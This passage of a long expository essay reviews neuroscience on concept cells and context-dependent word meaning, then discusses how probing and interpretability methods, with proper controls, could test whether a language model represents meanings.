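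Selectivity is also a matter of degree. *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* describes an experiment in which researchers analysed a patient's neural activity in real time and chose each new picture by its similarity in meaning to pictures that had already triggered a response. The response of concept cells declined gradually as the pictures became less similar, most steeply in the hippocampus. One would therefore expect a cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston to respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, as well.

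Concept cells can also respond to pictures that do not show their concept. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) recorded 61 concept neurons while 12 patients compared pictures. Thirty-three of the neurons responded, after a delay, to a picture of something else, but only when the task required comparing it with the neuron's concept. For example, a cell for a dog might become active when the patient sees a horse and has to compare it with a dog. The cells' firing patterns contained information about the relation between the two concepts, so a relation need not have its own cell.

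### The same person in different stories

A fixed set of concepts like Nissani's K requires cells that respond the same way in every context. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this with 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients. In each session the patients learned four short stories, two about one person and two about another. In one story, the narrator meets the actor Jackie Chan while visiting the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. Another story put Chan in a different situation. In some sessions a place replaced the person.

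Of the 33 units that responded to one of the two people or places, only one responded significantly differently depending on the story. None of the other 704 units distinguished between the stories while the patients were learning them. A statistical classifier given the activity of all units identified the person or place in 84 per cent of trials but the story in only 46 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The result was similar when patients retold the stories from memory without seeing the pictures, which is evidence that the responses were not alike just because the researchers had used the same photograph of a person in both stories.

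In rats and monkeys, by contrast, cells in the hippocampus often respond differently when the surroundings or the task change. Rey and colleagues suggest that the human brain stores an episode by activating several groups of cells together, such as one for Chan and one for the waterfalls. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*. In a task that combined pictures with questions, largely separate groups of cells represented the picture and the question, and only 50 neurons responded to specific combinations of the two.

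However, Jackie Chan is the same person in both stories, so a cell that represents him should not change. The experiment does not show what such cells do when context changes a word's meaning. Pronouns are a better test, since "she" refers to a different woman in each text. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, by Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues, reports recordings from hippocampal cells while patients read. A pronoun reactivated the cells that represented the person it referred to. The same word can therefore activate different concept cells, depending on the sentences before it.

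### Cells that follow words through a sentence

*Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2024) examined ordinary words rather than names of famous people, in a different part of the brain, the left prefrontal cortex. The researchers recorded 287 units in 13 participants, who were awake during surgery to implant deep brain stimulation electrodes and listened to an average of 131 sentences each. They sorted the words into nine groups, such as actions, food, animals and family.

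Forty-eight of the units responded selectively to one or two of these groups. Their selectivity was moderate, averaging 0.32 with one type of electrode and 0.42 with the other on an index where 0 means an equal response to all groups and 1 means a response to only one. A classifier using their combined activity guessed the right group for 36 per cent of words, against about 11 per cent by chance. A group such as "food" is also much broader than a concept such as "carrot", so these are not concept cells in the sense of the 2005 study.

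The cells were less selective without context. When seven participants heard the same words in random order, the selectivity index fell from 0.34 to 0.19 in the nine selective cells tested with the first type of electrode, and from 0.39 to 0.29 with the second. Jamali and colleagues also found that the cells' responses differed more between words that sound the same, such as "sun" and "son", than between words that sound different but belong to the same group, such as "son" and "dad". The responses therefore depended on meaning more than on sound. The nine word groups came from static embeddings, so they could not separate the senses of a word like "bank".

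Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine and their colleagues have since recorded from the hippocampus while patients listened to speech, and compared the recordings with language models. *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus* (Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues, 2025) treated the activity of hundreds of neurons during each word as a vector. The distances between these vectors matched those between the contextual vectors of models such as BERT, an early transformer. The relationship was reversed for Word2Vec, which produces static embeddings.

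Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, went further and found that the response to a word corresponds to a weighted sum:

response to word i ≈ a function of [wᵢ · e(i) + Σ wⱼ · e(j)], summed over the words j that form its context

Here e is a word's static embedding. The weights w correlated with the attention weights that a language model assigns to the same words. The formula resembles the one for an attention head, but that alone does not show that the brain computes attention scores. In any system that interprets words in context, some neighbouring words will influence the interpretation more than others, and these will often be the same words in different systems.

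*Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026), a summary of a preprint on 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 patients, departs furthest from the picture of concept cells. The patients listened to 47 minutes of spoken stories containing 7,346 words. A typical neuron responded to many words, and its preferred words were often less related to one another than randomly chosen words. On a scale from 0 (a neuron responds equally to all words) to 1 (it responds to only one), the average was 0.37. Each neuron's preferences also shifted from story to story in all 15 patients. The arrangement of the words' activity patterns stayed the same, in that two words with similar patterns in one story tended to have similar patterns in another.

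Yan and Hayden conclude that the hippocampus represents word meanings through patterns across many cells. As support, they show that simulated concept cells do not reproduce the distances between GPT-2's word vectors. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, if each simulated cell responds to only one concept, the population cannot represent that dogs are more like wolves than like spoons. Real concept cells also respond somewhat to related things, so they could carry some information about similarity.

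These findings seem to conflict with those of Rey and colleagues, who recorded from the same part of the brain and found that the story had almost no effect on firing, but the two studies used very different methods. Rey and colleagues repeated four stories about familiar people or places 10 to 15 times and looked for clear changes in firing. Yan and Hayden fitted a statistical model to thousands of words that the patients heard in passing, a method that can detect much smaller changes but depends more on the model. Recording the same cells with both methods would show whether the hippocampus contains two kinds of cells or one kind that behaves differently with familiar faces and with continuous speech.

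"Dog" and "perro" share a concept, so a study of bilingual patients is directly relevant to whether the brain has concept cells. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* reports that single neurons in the hippocampus were often tuned differently in the two languages, but the distances between the words' activity patterns were similar in both. The study had only four participants, all fluent in English and Spanish, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*. In this study, the meaning that translated words share showed up much more in the relations between activity patterns than in single cells.

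### What damage to the brain does to word meaning

Recordings show what cells respond to, while brain damage provides evidence about which parts of the brain people need to understand words. People with damage to the medial temporal lobe have severe difficulty remembering words or faces they saw a short time ago. The most famous case is Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed much of this region on both sides in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he could still hold conversations and largely kept the vocabulary he had learned before the operation. He learned few of the words that entered English afterwards. Some people who suffered damage to both hippocampi in childhood have acquired vocabularies in or near the normal range, despite remembering little of their daily lives.

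Damage further forward in the temporal lobes has nearly the opposite effect. In semantic dementia, the anterior temporal lobes gradually waste away. Patients still speak fluently and grammatically and often remember recent events fairly well, but they lose the meanings of words. A patient may first call a zebra a horse, then an animal, and later a thing. The loss also affects pictures, sounds and the use of objects. A patient may no longer know what a corkscrew is for, whether hearing the word or holding one.

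The contrast suggests that knowledge of word meanings depends more on the anterior temporal lobes than on the hippocampus. The contrast is imperfect because semantic dementia often damages the hippocampus and amygdala too, and Molaison's surgery spared parts of the hippocampus. But if concept cells in the medial temporal lobe were the only link between words and meanings, Molaison should have lost most of his vocabulary.

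*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* presents the leading account of concept cells. It proposes that they represent the meaning of what a person perceives for use in memory, so that the brain can quickly form new associations, such as having met a certain person in a certain place. Their meaning-like responses would then depend on processing elsewhere, though it is not known where. Jamali and colleagues write that researchers disagree about whether the brain processes meaning throughout the cortex or relies on a few hubs. They also note that it is unknown whether single cells in the temporal cortex are as selective as those they found.

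### A standard that human brains would meet

If having concepts required each concept to have its own neuron that responded to nothing else, human brains would not meet the requirement. A fairer comparison would apply the 2005 procedure to a language model. Researchers could give the model about 90 texts about various people, with several texts about each person, and look for neurons that respond to all the texts about one person and to hardly any others. A neuron that did this across different descriptions and languages could reasonably be called the counterpart of a concept cell, even if it turned out to respond to dozens of other things. However, 90 texts are too few to establish that a neuron responds to only one concept.

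A search limited to single neurons would also miss much of what the newer recordings found. Examined one at a time, the bilingual patients' cells would look largely language-specific, although the population preserved the relations between meanings. A fair test of brains and models therefore has to include patterns of activity, which in a model means directions as well as neurons. It should also include words whose meaning changes with the sentence, because a pattern that responds to "she" only when it refers to a particular person is better evidence of a concept than one that responds to the same name every time.

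Evidence from the brain gives little support to the requirement that a language model have a separate concept layer. Researchers have found concept cells scattered across several structures, among many cells that did not respond to anything shown on the screen, and people can lose much of the region containing these structures and still understand most words. Evidence from semantic dementia supports a different requirement, that the same knowledge should serve words, pictures and sounds. A model trained only on text cannot meet this requirement for pictures and sounds, but researchers can test whether it uses the same representations for synonyms, descriptions and translations.

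## How the meaning of a word depends on context

Nissani's model gives each word exactly one concept, but most English words have several meanings. *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous* (Trott and Bergen, 2023) cites earlier research in which about 7 per cent of English words have unrelated meanings and about 84 per cent have several related ones. Even a word with a single definition can differ in meaning from one sentence to another. Any brain or language model with one neuron per concept would have to handle this variation in meaning.

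### Four kinds of context-dependence

Homonymy means that one word form has unrelated meanings, as "bank" does in "river bank" and "savings bank". Polysemy means that one word has several related senses. "Newspaper", for example, can mean a printed object ("The newspaper is wet") or the company that publishes it ("The newspaper fired its editor").

Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "today", whose reference depends on who is speaking, where and when. "I" has the same meaning for everyone, roughly "whoever is speaking", but refers to a different person whenever the speaker changes.

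The philosopher Charles Travis drew attention to a less obvious kind of context-dependence, occasion-sensitivity, in which the truth of a sentence depends on the purpose for which someone says it. In his example, Pia has a Japanese maple with reddish-brown leaves and paints them green. Looking at the result, she says that the leaves are green, which is true. Then a botanist phones to ask for green leaves for a study of their chemistry. If Pia tells her that the maple's leaves are green, that is false. The leaves haven't changed, and "green" refers to colour both times.

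Three questions are enough to tell the four kinds apart:

| | Do speakers see a connection between the meanings? | Does it sound odd to use the word once for both? | Can a change of speaker alone change the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonymy ("bank") | No | Yes | No |
| Polysemy ("newspaper") | Yes | Often | No |
| Indexicals ("I") | Yes | Does not apply | Yes |
| Occasion-sensitivity ("green") | Yes | No | No |

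"The newspaper is wet and fired its editor" sounds like a joke, but "The lawn and the painted leaves are green" sounds normal. If Anna says "I am hungry" and Ben repeats her words, he makes a new claim, about himself. If Pia says that her leaves are green and Ben tells a botanist "Pia's leaves are green", he makes the same claim she did.

The answers are not always this clear. Trott and Bergen discuss the verb "paint", which applies to both portraits and the stripes in a car park. "I'm painting and Ben is too" sounds odd if one person is painting a portrait and the other is painting stripes, but it is fine to say that both try to get the colour on evenly when they paint. People also say that they are enjoying a book but wish it had larger print, using "book" once to mean both the story and the object. A word's history does not settle whether its meanings are related, either. "Flour" and "flower"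 come from the same French word and had the same spelling until the 18th century, but few speakers today would connect them.

### Stored senses and core meanings

The simplest theory is that memory works like a dictionary, with a separate entry for each sense, and that context determines which entry a listener uses. This theory can account for irregular cases. "Chicken" and "lamb" can each mean an animal or its meat, but "pig" normally means only the animal, so it would have no entry for the meat. The theory also fits a memory experiment by Klein and Murphy, which Trott and Bergen describe. People who had seen the phrase "wrapping paper" were better at recognising "paper" later in "shredded paper" than in "liberal paper", where it means a newspaper.

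But it is hard to decide how many meanings such a list should include. *On the Meaning of Words and Dinosaur Bones* (Elman, 2009) points out that the Oxford English Dictionary has one sense for the verb "cut" with an object, while the word database WordNet has 41. A plain list also doesn't distinguish related meanings from unrelated ones. In *Children Make Use of Relationships Across Meanings in Word Learning* (Floyd and Goldberg, 2020), both adults and children between four and a half and seven learned invented words with several meanings more easily when those meanings were related.

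In a second theory, each word has one core meaning, which general rules adjust. The linguist James Pustejovsky's example is "bake", which always means a change caused by heat. Baking a potato changes a potato that already exists, while baking a cake creates the cake. On his account, the difference comes from combining the verb with its object, so people need to remember only one entry for "bake". Rules also explain how people understand new uses. Someone who has never heard of eating ostrich will understand "We had ostrich for dinner".

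Other versions of this theory rely on pragmatics, the listener's reasoning about what the speaker intends. If someone says "I can't drive, I've been drinking", the listener takes "drinking" to mean drinking alcohol, because the remark would otherwise be pointless.

In its strong form, the core theory predicts that people can switch between related senses as easily as they repeat one sense. Klein and Murphy's results contradict this. Defenders reply that applying a rule takes time and that a recently used rule is easier to apply again. This reconciles the theory with the results, but makes its predictions hard to distinguish from those of a theory in which each sense is listed separately. According to *Are lexical representations graded or discrete?*, most research assumes a compromise, with two entries for "bat" and one shared entry for "paper".

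### Word knowledge without stored meanings

Elman rejects entries altogether. He bases his alternative on the simple recurrent network, an early neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that changes with each word:

new state = F(previous state, current word)

The network's weights determine the function F, and no step involves looking up a meaning. The word changes the state much as a kick changes the motion of a rolling ball. The result depends on both the kick and how the ball was already moving. Elman trained such networks to predict the next word, and their states came to group words by grammatical category and by meaning. He argues from this that a system can have knowledge about words without a dictionary.

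Elman holds that what a word contributes to a sentence depends on the words before it, whereas a dictionary view gives each word its own meaning, independent of any sentence.

His main argument comes from experiments on what readers expect. Readers were slower on "The mechanic checked the spelling" than on "The journalist checked the spelling", and recordings of brain activity showed a difference at the word "spelling". Readers also slowed down at "wood" in a sentence about using scissors to cut expensive wood. After "The lifeguard saved", people normally expect a person, but a preceding story about a sale could make them expect money. The verb form also mattered, since people named the word "arena" faster after "was skating" but not after "had skated".

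If the entry for "cut" contained all such expectations, it would need to cover every combination of person, tool, place and situation. A hundred of each would make 100 million combinations. Elman concludes that no list could anticipate them all.

However, these experiments measured what people expect to come next, not what a word means. "Cut" might have the same meaning for surgeons and lumberjacks, and readers might simply know what surgeons and lumberjacks do. Elman accepts that this explanation could fit the data if knowledge of the world affects reading quickly enough, but he rejects it because he sees no principled line between knowledge of a word and knowledge of the world. But the two could still differ without a sharp line between them, so his experiments are stronger evidence against a complete list of uses than against stored meanings in general.

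In *Ad hoc cognition*, Casasanto and Lupyan (2011) extend the idea from words to concepts. They suggest that people construct every concept each time they use it, that all words are "infinitely polysemous" and that no idea is the same twice. In *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity*, Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026) apply this view to research on how language affects thought. They trace it to Lawrence Barsalou's 1983 work on categories that people make up for a particular goal, such as things to save from a burning house.

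If concepts had no stable part, it would be hard to explain how people add to their knowledge of cats over the years. One solution is to distinguish what a person has in memory from the part that is active at a given moment. Someone's knowledge of bicycles can stay much the same while a flat tyre and a race bring different parts of it to mind. This distinction explains flexible use, but it is incompatible with the claim that concepts have no stable basis.

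### The minimalist reply

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore think that theories like these greatly exaggerate how much meaning depends on context. On their view, called semantic minimalism, only a short list of words is context-sensitive, mainly indexicals such as "I", "now" and "that". Once a listener has settled what those words refer to and which meaning of any ambiguous word applies, the sentence has a minimal content that is the same on every occasion. Speakers can use the sentence to convey much more than that content. Pia's words have the same minimal content both times, but when she talks to the botanist she also conveys the false claim that the leaves are naturally green.

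Cappelen and Lepore support this with a test based on reports. Anyone can report Pia's remark as "Pia said that the leaves are green", whatever their purpose. But if Pia says "I am tired", nobody else can report it as "Pia said that I am tired". By this test, "I" is context-sensitive and "green" is not.

They also argue that one can invent a story like the one about the painted leaves for almost any word. If such stories showed that a word has no fixed content, nobody could understand a sentence without knowing the circumstances in which it was used. But people who find a sentence on a scrap of paper usually understand something.

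Critics ask whether the minimal content, that the leaves are green, is true of painted leaves. Cappelen and Lepore answer that a theory of meaning doesn't have to settle this, because the question is about what it is to be green. Their critics think a content that leaves the question open explains little about communication. The critics can also dispute the test, since a person who reports Pia's remark may be using "green" as she did. Much of this disagreement is about how much of what a speaker conveys should count as the meaning of the sentence. Both sides accept that listeners often need something more specific than the words alone provide.

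### An experiment on discrete and graded meaning

Trott and Bergen tested the psychological theories against one another. They wrote four sentences for each of 104 ambiguous words, two for each of two meanings. "They liked the marinated lamb" and "They liked the roasted lamb" use the same sense of "lamb", while "They liked the friendly lamb" uses another. They consulted two dictionaries to decide which uses belonged to different senses.

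They also needed a measure of how different two contexts are that didn't depend on dictionaries. For this they took the contextual vectors a and b that BERT, the early transformer, produces for the two occurrences of a word, and calculated the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. If the mind stores only entries, switching between entries should slow people down, but the distance should have no further effect. If there are no entries, only the distance should affect their speed.

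The participants were 180 students in the first experiment and 187 in the second. They read sentences one at a time and pressed a key to indicate whether each made sense. The two sentences in a pair appeared one after the other and contained the same ambiguous word. These pairs were mixed with others that contained nonsense. Trott and Bergen analysed the responses to the second sentence of each ambiguous-word pair.

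In the first experiment, participants answered correctly 89.3 per cent of the time when the sense stayed the same and 79.9 per cent when it changed, with average response times of 1,068 and 1,159 milliseconds. The change of sense still had an effect after Trott and Bergen allowed for distance, which is evidence against a theory with no entries. But people also responded more slowly when the distance was greater, whether or not the sense changed, which is evidence against a theory with only entries. Distance had no detectable effect on accuracy. The second experiment showed the same pattern.

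Trott and Bergen conclude that meaning varies continuously but that senses distort the distances between uses, bringing uses of the same sense closer together and pushing uses of different senses further apart. People responded more slowly when the contexts were further apart, even between two uses of the same sense. This is evidence against a more extreme version they considered, in which all uses of a sense collapse into one point. They found no sign that a change of sense mattered more for homonyms than for polysemous words, though a single task cannot show that the mind treats the two alike.

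Comparing BERT's distances between two uses of a word with people's ratings of how related the uses were helps show how large the distortion might be. The correlation between the distances and the ratings had a magnitude of 0.58. Subtracting 0.4 from the distance when dictionaries gave the two uses the same sense, and adding 0.4 when they gave different senses, raised it to 0.76. The best adjustment based on the distances alone, without the dictionaries, raised it to 0.62.

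BERT's distances therefore lacked information that people seem to have about word senses. Its vectors may still have contained that information, because cosine distance reduces two whole vectors to one number. In the two-neuron example with "bank", one direction separated water from money perfectly even though the vectors also differed in other ways. BERT is also a small model from 2018. Trott and Bergen tried a larger version, which matched people's ratings better but predicted their response times less well.

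### What the theories predict for a system with one node per concept

A system could have a separate node for each concept, where a node is a neuron or any other single unit. Such a system might process the verb "run" in "The boy runs", "The cheetah runs" and "The clock runs".

If people store a list of senses for "run", the system could have a node for each, such as one for moving fast on legs and another for a machine working. The boy and the cheetah would activate the first node, and the clock would activate the second. The system would also need some way for the word "clock" to affect which node becomes active, but nothing about the meanings would prevent this design.

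If "run" has a single core meaning, all three sentences would activate the same node, which might stand for carrying on in the normal way. The specific meaning would come from combining this node with those for boys, cheetahs or clocks. A researcher looking for a node for clocks running would find none, even though the system could work out what the sentence means. Minimalists would expect something similar for "green", with one node for its constant content and a separate process that works out what Pia means to convey.

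If there are only uses, each sentence produces its own state. Suppose that a state consists of two numbers, one for the use of legs and one for speed, with these invented values:

| Sentence | Legs | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| The boy runs | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The cheetah runs | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| The clock runs | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The state for the boy is closer to the one for the cheetah (a distance of about 0.61) than to the one for the clock (about 0.85). A node that is on for legs and off otherwise could not distinguish the boy from the cheetah. Adding a node for cheetahs would fix this case, but a toddler, a horse or a person running in deep snow would require still more nodes. No fixed set of nodes with one meaning each could cover every case, in a brain or a machine.

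A finite number of neurons can represent graded meaning. The two numbers in the table can distinguish any number of ways of running, because each can take many values. Even nodes that are only on or off can represent far more in combination than separately. Twenty of them can represent 20 meanings if each meaning has its own node, but together they can form 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different patterns. Graded meaning is therefore a problem for a concept layer with one neuron per concept, but it is compatible with concepts as directions or patterns.

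Trott and Bergen's results suggest that word meaning involves both distinct senses and finer differences within each sense. If each sense were represented only by an on-off node, all uses of that sense would be represented identically, which resembles a version of their theory that their data contradict. Nodes for senses could still exist alongside other activity that represents the finer differences.

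### Surrounding text and situation

So far "context" has meant two things. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, calls the text around a word "co-text" and reserves "context" for something broader, which includes the situation, the speaker's purpose and the culture. In "The bank was muddy", the co-text is enough to identify the meaning of "bank". But a note on an office door that says "I'll be back in an hour" is of little use to someone who doesn't know who wrote it or when. In Durt's example, "This is a very insightful paper" can be sincere praise or sarcasm, and the sentence alone doesn't show which.

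A language model receives only text, or other data that it processes in the same way. Durt argues that it therefore has no access to context in the broad sense and doesn't understand language. But the text can supply much of the missing context. If, in a story, Pia is talking to a botanist about leaf chemistry, a reader can work out what "green" means. Developers often add the current date to an assistant's input so that the model can work out which date "today" refers to. Durt accepts that text can compensate for missing context to a surprising degree, because people wrote it in real situations and its patterns reflect how they use language. He denies that this amounts to understanding, and he thinks adding cameras or other sensors would only give the model more co-text.

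One objection to that last step is that a brain also receives only nerve signals. Durt would reply that the world is already meaningful to people before they learn to speak. This dispute concerns the referential reading of the critics' claim, which is separate from the question of whether a model has a common representation for different words about the same thing.

Missing information about the situation has limited bearing on whether a language model has concept neurons. A model that reads only "Meet me at the bank" cannot know which kind of bank the writer means, and neither can a person, but both might still have the concepts of a riverside and a financial institution.

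### Stable concepts and unstable words

Words can therefore change their meaning with context even if the concepts behind them stay the same. "Bank", "riverside" and the German "Ufer" can all express the concept of the land beside a river. "Bank" does so only in some sentences, but the concept is the same in each of them. Similarly, in the case of Pia's leaves, "looks green" and "is naturally green" could be two stable concepts that English speakers express with the one word "green".

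Casasanto and Lupyan would object that concepts also change with context. They may be right about the details, since a riverside brings different things to mind in a fishing story than in a flood report. But people can recognise that both are about the land beside a river, and a system needs only enough stability to represent what the two have in common.

In a language model, a concept neuron for the riverside would respond to "bank" only in sentences about rivers. It would also respond to "riverside" and the German word "Ufer".

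## What would show that a network represents a meaning

A neuron that seems to represent riversides would show that a language model has the concept of a riverside only if researchers had ruled out other explanations for the neuron's behaviour. The conclusion would also depend on what they meant by "concept".

### Definitions of "concept"

Many researchers who study the internals of trained networks treat a concept as a low-dimensional subspace of a model's activations, according to Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The simplest such subspace is a single direction. This definition is so permissive that a direction indicating whether the current token is "bank" would count as a concept, even if it didn't distinguish riverbanks from financial banks.

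Beckmann and Queloz (2025) set a stricter standard in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They hold that a model has something like a concept when one internal feature unifies the different ways in which an entity or property can appear. The direction for the token "bank" fails this definition because it doesn't respond to "riverside". Their main example of a unifying feature, from Claude 3 Sonnet, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. It activated most strongly only when the bridge was present, which suggests that it did not stand for bridges or landmarks in general. When researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz also require that a concept can be applied wrongly.

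The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, regards "concept" as a theoretical term with several possible definitions. A narrow definition requires only that a system can combine the representation freely with others, as people can think of a glass riverside without having seen one. A demanding definition would also require much of what accompanies conceptual thought in humans, such as working memory, inhibition and monitoring one's own thinking. The Golden Gate feature might meet the narrow definition, but holding it at a high value doesn't test whether it combines freely with other features. No neuron or direction could meet the demanding definition by itself, because that definition applies to the whole system.

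The critics deny that language models contain anything that stands for what different expressions have in common. Beckmann and Queloz's definition comes closest to describing what the critics deny.

### Criteria for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for the claim that a model's activations represent a property of its input:

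- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

These criteria apply to any property, including which word the text contains. Showing that activations represent a meaning requires two further findings. The representation has to stay the same when different wording expresses the same meaning, and it has to change when the same word is used with a different meaning.

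### Reading the meaning from the activations

Harding tests for information with a probe. The amount of information that the activations h carry about the meaning Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the meaning and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. If "bank" means a riverside in half of the sentences and a lender in the other half, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, is never lower than H(Z | h). An expected error of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the meaning.

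A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with meaning. For example, with vectors of 2,880 numbers, as in gpt-oss-120b, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 2,881 sentences. Testing the probe on new sentences guards against this, unless they reuse words from the training sentences, because the probe may have memorised a label for each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for such memorisation. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early model that takes context into account. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word received one of 45 labels at random and kept it in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2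 per cent on the control task, a difference of 26.0 points, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its success on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label every time, whereas in real English it can be a noun or a verb. The same problem arises with "bank". *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task comes from the probe alone. The method it introduces scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, although the paper's other tests suggested high selectivity.

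A better control for "bank" would assign random labels to the neighbouring words, such as A for "canoe" and "interest" and B for "reeds" and "loan". If a probe at "bank" learned these labels as easily as the real meanings, it might be detecting the neighbours. Researchers could also test the probe on sentences with neighbours absent from training, such as "heron".

The result should stand out from the spread of the control scores as well as from their average. A score of 0.7 is impressive if random directions score between 0.48 and 0.52, but not if they score between 0.3 and 0.7. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses both random labels and random directions as controls and compares its results with the spread of each.

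### Two methods that failed their controls

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) used two established methods to study how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog", and concluded that neither method gave trustworthy explanations.

The first method predicts properties of things from the static embeddings of their names. Psychologists have compiled lists of such properties, for example that a dog has four legs. Abdelhalim and colleagues trained a linear method and a small neural network to predict the properties on three of these lists from BERT's embeddings. They then repeated this with shuffled properties and with random noise. They also had the method predict each list from itself, which gives a ceiling for the score:

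| Property list | Number of concepts | Real properties | Ceiling | Shuffled properties | Ceiling when shuffled | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 541 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 4,436 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 535 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

The scores for the first two lists measure how well the ten highest-rated properties match the listed ones, and the scores for the third are correlations. In Abdelhalim and colleagues' figures, real properties scored about two and a half to three times as high as shuffled ones, which contradicts their statement that the two scored nearly the same. The figures also show that a correlation of 0.30 on the Binder list is possible without any knowledge of meaning.

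In another, more damaging control, they replaced the correct categories on the McRae list with random ones, so that a dog might be listed as a kind of vehicle, and left the other properties alone. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. A good overall score is therefore almost no evidence that the embeddings contain the right categories, which is what they wanted to know. The experiment also did not test contextual vectors.

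The second method interprets attention weights as relations between words. *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs* (2024) found that attention patterns differ between sentences that link a thing to its category and similar sentences that don't, and presented this as an initial sign of abstraction. Abdelhalim and colleagues later shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions. The resulting attention diagrams still looked linguistically structured, so a plausible diagram is poor evidence that a network represents a meaning.

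They also found that by the middle layers the vector at a position was much less similar to the token's static embedding, though they give no figures. A line in a diagram from "Labradoodle" to "dog" may therefore connect two mixtures of information from several words. This doesn't count against concepts, because a vector at "bank" that contains information from "canoe" should differ from the static embedding.

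### The same meaning in different words

A feature can look meaningful even if it only detects a token. Heap and colleagues showed this with untrained models. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random ones. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the trained and the random models. A language model wrote an explanation of what activated each learned direction, then used that explanation to judge which of a set of marked tokens activated it.

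In the larger models, the explanations for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell to near chance. A random network evidently preserves enough information about which token it received that some directions respond consistently to "bank", so "responds to the word 'bank'" is an accurate explanation of those directions.

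In the trained models, directions in later layers responded to a greater variety of tokens, while in the random models, directions mostly remained tied to one token or a few. A claim about concepts therefore needs both a comparison with an untrained network and a test with different words for the same thing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem is widespread. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Using standard statistics, they found brain regions that appeared to respond to social emotions. According to the paper, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of random networks.

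Choosing examples by their activation can also mislead researchers, who often interpret a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 texts, and the top 20 are all about riversides, but only 98 of the other 980 are. Someone who looked only at the top 20 would call it a riverside neuron, although 88 per cent of the texts that activate it are about something else. Researchers can guard against this error by sampling texts from all levels of activation. They should also choose some texts about riversides in advance, because the neuron may be inactive on many of them.

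A neuron that responds to both "bank" and "shore" might stand for something broader, such as water or nature. The test texts should therefore include closely related concepts, such as a lake, a canoe and a field.

### The same word with different meanings

A contextual vector for "bank" changes whenever the surrounding words change, even if the meaning doesn't. Showing that it differs between a river sentence and a money sentence is therefore not enough. Researchers need to vary the word and the meaning separately, which takes four kinds of sentence. Compared with "The canoe drifted towards the bank", they are:

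| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | Reeds grew along the bank | The loan came from the bank |
| Different word | Reeds grew along the shore | The loan came from the lender |

The important word comes last, so that a model that draws only on earlier tokens has all the relevant information when it reaches it. "Shore" and "lender" are only approximate synonyms of the two meanings of "bank", and a real test would use many words and sentences. If each name below stands for the average activation in one cell, two differences summarise the result:

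word effect = ½ (bank of a river + bank for money) − ½ (shore + lender)

meaning effect = ½ (bank of a river + shore) − ½ (bank for money + lender)

Different theories predict different patterns. The following activations are invented:

| What the neuron stands for | Bank (river) | Bank (money) | Shore | Lender | Word effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
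| One sense of one word | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A concept that several words share | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Nothing fixed, only similarity between uses | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

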